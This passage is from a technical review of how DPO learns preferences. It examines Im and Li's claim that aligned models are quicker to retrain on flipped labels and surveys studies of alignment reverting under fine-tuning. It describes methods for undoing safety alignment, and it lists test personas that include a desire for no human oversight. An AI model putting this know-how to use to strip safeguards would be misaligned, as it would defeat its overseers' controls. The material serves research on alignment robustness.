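A straight line fits these errors well, with R² values of 0.95 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen, as expected from the factor K in the bound. But each line is fitted to only four points, and the personas were drawn at random separately for each number of personas. For example, the single-persona run used "subscribes to rule utilitarianism", while the two-persona run used agreeableness and a desire for no human oversight in some situations. Some of the increase could therefore come from harder personas. The results are also averaged over all the personas in a run, which could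 hide a few poorly separated personas that account for most of the errors.

### Choosing and weighting preference pairs

A developer who wants to change the order of learning can select or reweight the training data. Much of the research on these methods uses "distinguishability" differently from Im and Li. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* uses it for the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers to one prompt, usually measured as a difference in reward scores. Im and Li measure a distance between the embeddings of two groups of prompts.

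Several methods in the survey give more influence to pairs with a large quality gap. ODPO requires a larger reward margin for such pairs, and Ada-DPO gives them more weight. Curri-DPO sorts the pairs and trains on the largest gaps first. If an important preference depends on subtle differences between answers, all three methods could further delay learning it.

Other methods work in the opposite direction. GRPO (not the reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same acronym) minimizes the loss of the worst-off group of annotators. Applied to behaviours instead of annotators, it would shift weight to a behaviour as soon as its loss lagged behind. This is close to the remedy Im and Li ask for, but in last-layer training it could not equalize the first-step gains of two behaviours whose directions overlap too much.

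A large quality gap may also matter less than these methods assume. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to score several answers to each prompt, then built training sets that varied the quality of the preferred answers and their gap from the rejected ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these sets with DPO and tested it on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. With the gap held roughly constant, improving the preferred answers raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When only the rejected answers changed, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8.

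In a further test on the UltraFeedback dataset, Pan and colleagues kept the worst answer as the rejected one and improved the preferred answer from low quality to the best available. The score rose from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best answer always preferred, changing the quality of the rejected answer moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. They explain the asymmetry by the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, which is proportional to

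(π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x),

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. Two sets of rejected answers can differ greatly and still give nearly the same policy, provided they differ only where preferred answers are rare.

These results concern how good the trained model is, so they do not contradict Im and Li's theory about how fast a model learns and in what order. They suggest that a developer who selects pairs only for a wide gap between the two answers may gain little unless the preferred answers also improve.

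A feature that nobody intended to teach can also separate a behaviour's positive statements from its negative ones. Suppose the two sets also differ in style, so that b_i = u + v, where u is the intended difference, v is the difference in style, and u and v are at right angles. The first step of training on this behaviour alone raises the average margin in proportion to ‖u‖² + ‖v‖². If v is twice as long as u, style accounts for four fifths of the gain. The behaviour would look highly distinguishable and its loss would fall quickly, but the model would mostly have learned to recognize a style.

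In ordinary preference data, length is the obvious candidate for a behaviour learned early, since preferred answers may tend to be longer. The survey names length bias as one of the problems that DPO research addresses. Im and Li's theory does not extend directly to this case. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* works out how the reward changes for answers of many tokens. The change still involves inner products between embeddings, but now at every position in the answer, along with terms that depend on the model's output probabilities. Im and Li derive no guarantee for this setting, so whether DPO learns length before substance would have to be tested experimentally.

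## Why a model aligned with DPO may be quicker to retrain the other way

Anyone who can change a model's weights can train it further on data that reward the opposite answers. Im and Li argue that this training, with the preference labels swapped, should go faster from a model already aligned with DPO than from its base model. They reason that full DPO training moves the embeddings of positive and negative statements further apart, and that greater separation makes learning faster.

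This is consistent with the finding that better separated data tolerates more random label errors. Random errors weaken the training signal, whereas flipping every label reverses its sign without weakening it.

### Embeddings before and after DPO

Im and Li plotted Llama-2-7B's final embeddings of positive and negative statements before and after full DPO training. Across the five behaviours from their single-behaviour experiments, the two groups generally moved further apart, and each became more compact relative to the distance between them. For "subscribes to average utilitarianism", the least distinguishable of the five, the same change appeared at β = 0.001, 0.1 and 1. It also appeared in Mistral-7B for that behaviour and for "willingness to make acausal trades". They report no distances, so the size of the change is unknown.

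Their theorems hold the embeddings fixed, so they do not predict this change, but a simple extension makes it plausible. If gradient descent could move each embedding freely, it would push the embeddings of positive statements along the decision boundary W_B = W_U[Yes] − W_U[No] and those of negative statements the opposite way. Shifts of δW_B and −δW_B change the difference of means from μ₊ − μ₋ to μ₊ − μ₋ + 2δW_B, which is longer whenever W_B already points somewhat toward μ₊ − μ₋. In a real network, the embeddings all depend on the same weights and cannot move independently, but the loss still pushes them in these directions.

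Swapping the labels reverses both pushes. Training the whole network on the swapped labels may therefore start by moving the two groups closer together, which would reduce the separation that is supposed to speed up the training.

### Training on flipped labels

To simulate misalignment, Im and Li swapped the preferred and rejected answers, so that the preferred answer was No for positive statements and Yes for negative ones. They ran the same full training twice, once from the base Llama-2-7B and once from a copy already trained with DPO on the original labels. The loss fell much faster when training started from the aligned copy, for "subscribes to average utilitarianism" and for the highly distinguishable "subscribes to Buddhism". Mistral-7B gave the same result on "subscribes to average utilitarianism" and "willingness to make acausal trades".

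Two of these three behaviours are ordinary beliefs, and flipping the labels for "subscribes to Buddhism" only trains the model to reject Buddhist statements. The experiments test how easily a trained preference can be reversed, whether or not the reversal does any harm.

Im and Li ran a further test on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between two chatbot replies. They trained Llama-2-7B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They aligned the model on the original labels, then trained both it and the base model on swapped labels for one epoch. The aligned model's loss again fell faster. Within the first 100 steps, its gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected replies had returned to near the base model's level.

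This is the only flipped-label result on ordinary dialogue. Preference distinguishability does not directly explain it, because such data has no separate groups of Yes prompts and No prompts.

### What the theorems support

Im and Li say the faster fall in loss is consistent with Theorems 4.1 and 4.3. But Theorem 4.1 is an upper bound, so it can't guarantee faster learning.

Theorem 4.3, the guarantee on accuracy, does not apply when an aligned model is retrained on swapped labels, because it assumes that the starting boundary does not oppose the labels (φ ≥ 0). The product W_B·(μ₊ − μ₋) equals the average log-odds of Yes over No on positive statements minus the average on negative ones, and successful alignment makes it positive. Swapping the labels reverses the target direction to μ₋ − μ₊, so the cosine changes from φ to −φ. Theorem 4.2 allows a negative starting cosine, but the increase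 it guarantees is at most (1 + φ)²/156, which is less than 0.026. A boundary that clearly opposes the new labels at the start could therefore still oppose them after the permitted steps.

The first-step formula better supports the idea that an aligned model may be quicker to retrain the other way, because under it the initial fall in loss is proportional to the squared distance between the groups, whichever answer the labels favour. However, the formula covers only last-layer training and assumes that every margin starts at zero, which is true only if the starting model is also the reference model.

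### What a faster fall in loss means

Im and Li define the reference model as the model before any RLHF. However, they do not state which reference they used when they trained the aligned model on flipped labels, and how to interpret the loss curves depends on that choice.

The lowest training loss in Im and Li's full training at β = 0.01 was about 0.35. If every statement has the same margin, this loss corresponds to a margin of 0.87 and a rise of 87 in the log-odds of the preferred answer. This example assumes that later training on flipped labels also brings the loss down to 0.35.

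| Starting model | Reference model | Loss at the start | Weight of each example at the start | Log-odds of the original answer at loss 0.35, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.69 | 0.50 | 87 lower |
| Aligned | Aligned | 0.69 | 0.50 | the same |
| Aligned | Base | 1.22 | 0.70 | 87 lower |

If the aligned model is its own reference, a loss of 0.35 means only that retraining has returned it to where the base model began. A base model with the same loss has moved the same distance from that starting point toward the reversed preferences. If the base model is the reference in both runs, equal losses mean equal log-odds, but the aligned model starts with a higher loss and more weight on each example. In last-layer training, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the square of that weight, so the aligned model's loss would at first fall about twice as fast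 as the base model's even if the embeddings had not separated.

With either reference, the aligned model's loss may fall faster without its answer changing sooner. Suppose the base model favours the original answer by log-odds of 2. Its answer changes once the log-odds fall by 2, whereas the aligned model's must fall by 89. At the first-step rate, the aligned model's answer would change first only if its two groups were more than 6.7 times as far apart as the base model's. They could be, since the distances measured in Llama-3.1-8B are small compared with the length of an embedding, but Im and Li don't report how far apart the two models' groups are or how accurate the models are on the new labels.

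Im and Li's HH-RLHF test is good evidence that further training can quickly undo alignment, because it measures log-probabilities directly and the result does not depend on the reference model. Their loss curves show that the aligned model's loss falls faster, though separation may not be the only reason. None of their experiments shows that the aligned model ends up worse than a base model after the same flipped-label training.

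Separation between two groups should also speed up retraining in either direction, because the distance between them is the same whichever group should get the answer Yes. A model trained on flipped labels should therefore be quick to realign, though Im and Li did not test this.

### A pull toward pre-training

Three later accounts of fragile alignment bear on these gaps, though none cites Im and Li. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, examined whether more alignment leaves a model worse off in the end. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (positive film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster and ended up lower. On film reviews, the fast drop also appeared when the second stage was DPO with swapped preferences,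 and a similar effect appeared when the negative data came first. The study compared models with more and less positive training, but did not include a base model that skipped the positive stage.

Ji and colleagues explain the drop by "elasticity", a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training. They treat a language model as a compressor of all its training data. They argue that because there is far more pre-training data than alignment data, further fine-tuning damages the model's fit to the alignment data far more than its fit to the pre-training data. On their account, retraining is easier when it moves the model back toward its pre-training behaviour, whereas Im and Li's explanation by separation favours no direction.

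The formula behind elasticity doesn't match these experiments well. It describes a model trained on pre-training data, alignment data and new data together, not in sequence. When the pre-training set is by far the largest, each new example reduces the fit to the alignment data by an amount roughly proportional to 1/|D₁|, where |D₁| is the size of the pre-training set. This rate doesn't depend on the amount of alignment data, and it falls as pre-training grows. But in the experiments, scores dropped faster with more positive data and with more pre-training. A pull toward the pre-trained behaviour should also stop once the model reaches it, so it doesn't explain why the more aligned models ended up below the less aligned ones.

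Ji and colleagues also trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers, and earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers. The first direction gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Here too, a lower loss does not necessarily mean easier learning, since the earlier checkpoints' answers may be more predictable.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on elasticity and finds that examples with large gradients cause much more reversion than others. These are the examples where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the new targets. DPO behaves similarly when the base model is the reference, because the better the model has learned a pair, the more weight that pair gets after the preference labels are swapped.

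### Rebound and faster relearning

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) study supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. They split each change in the probability of an aligned answer into a "driving force" from the training data and a "rebound force" from the model's current distribution.

Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the aligned one probability p, and each training step acts directly on the two answers' scores. A step toward the aligned answer raises p by 2ηp(1 − p)², and a step toward the other answer lowers it by 2ηp²(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the step toward the other answer is nine times as large as the step toward the aligned one. But the step toward the other answer is largest at p = ⅔, and at p = 0.99 it is about an eighth of its size at p = 0.9. Very strong alignment therefore makes reversal faster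 relative to further alignment, but slower to begin in absolute terms.

Huang and colleagues trained base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters toward a behaviour, then away from it, then toward it again. In the second stage the score quickly returned to its baseline, however long the first stage had lasted. This happened whether the models were first trained toward safety or toward misaligned answers. Safety training on a single fixed refusal sentence also wore off faster than training on varied refusals.

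Huang and colleagues started the third stage from checkpoints whose scores had returned to the baseline. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. Matching the scores removes the difference in starting behaviour that complicates Im and Li's comparison.

Behaviour can thus return to the baseline while the model keeps a trace of its earlier training. In one run on safety data, Gemma-2-2B was aligned for 1,024 steps and then returned to its baseline safety score. It still gave the alignment data an average log-probability of −1.041 per token, against −1.376 for the base model. Embeddings that stay separated after the answers have reverted could be part of this trace, which would fit Im and Li's account, but Huang and colleagues did not measure embeddings and left DPO to future work.

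### Sensitive directions in the weights

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety. It estimates the damage from a small change Δθ in the weights as about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The paper argues that a few directions account for most of the model's sensitivity to such changes. Even if harmless training initially avoids those directions, the curvature of its loss can bend the path toward them. Movement along them then grows as t², where t is training time, so the damage grows as t⁴.

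Training on data that directly target alignment moves the weights along the sensitive directions from the start, and the damage grows as t². Springer and colleagues treat this as the simpler case, and it includes flipped-label training. Their theory therefore complements Im and Li's.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and rated the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after training on 100 maths problems and to 4.51 after training on openly harmful data. The overlap between the weight changes and the sensitive directions mostly separated more damaging datasets from less damaging ones, though not clearly with LoRA. These results support the role of sensitive directions but do not test the t⁴ law.

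*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that alignment makes a model's safety behaviour less sensitive to weight changes, whereas Springer and colleagues associate alignment with high sensitivity. Either could happen in the two-answer case. Sensitivity in the last layer is p(1 − p) times the squared effect of a weight change on the log-odds. Greater separation can increase that effect, but growing confidence reduces p(1 − p), from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

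According to *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the model's internal representation of safety intact but disrupts the late layers that turn it into a refusal. Something similar may happen in flipped-label training. If the positive and negative statements stay well separated inside the model, retraining only has to change which answer the model gives to each group.
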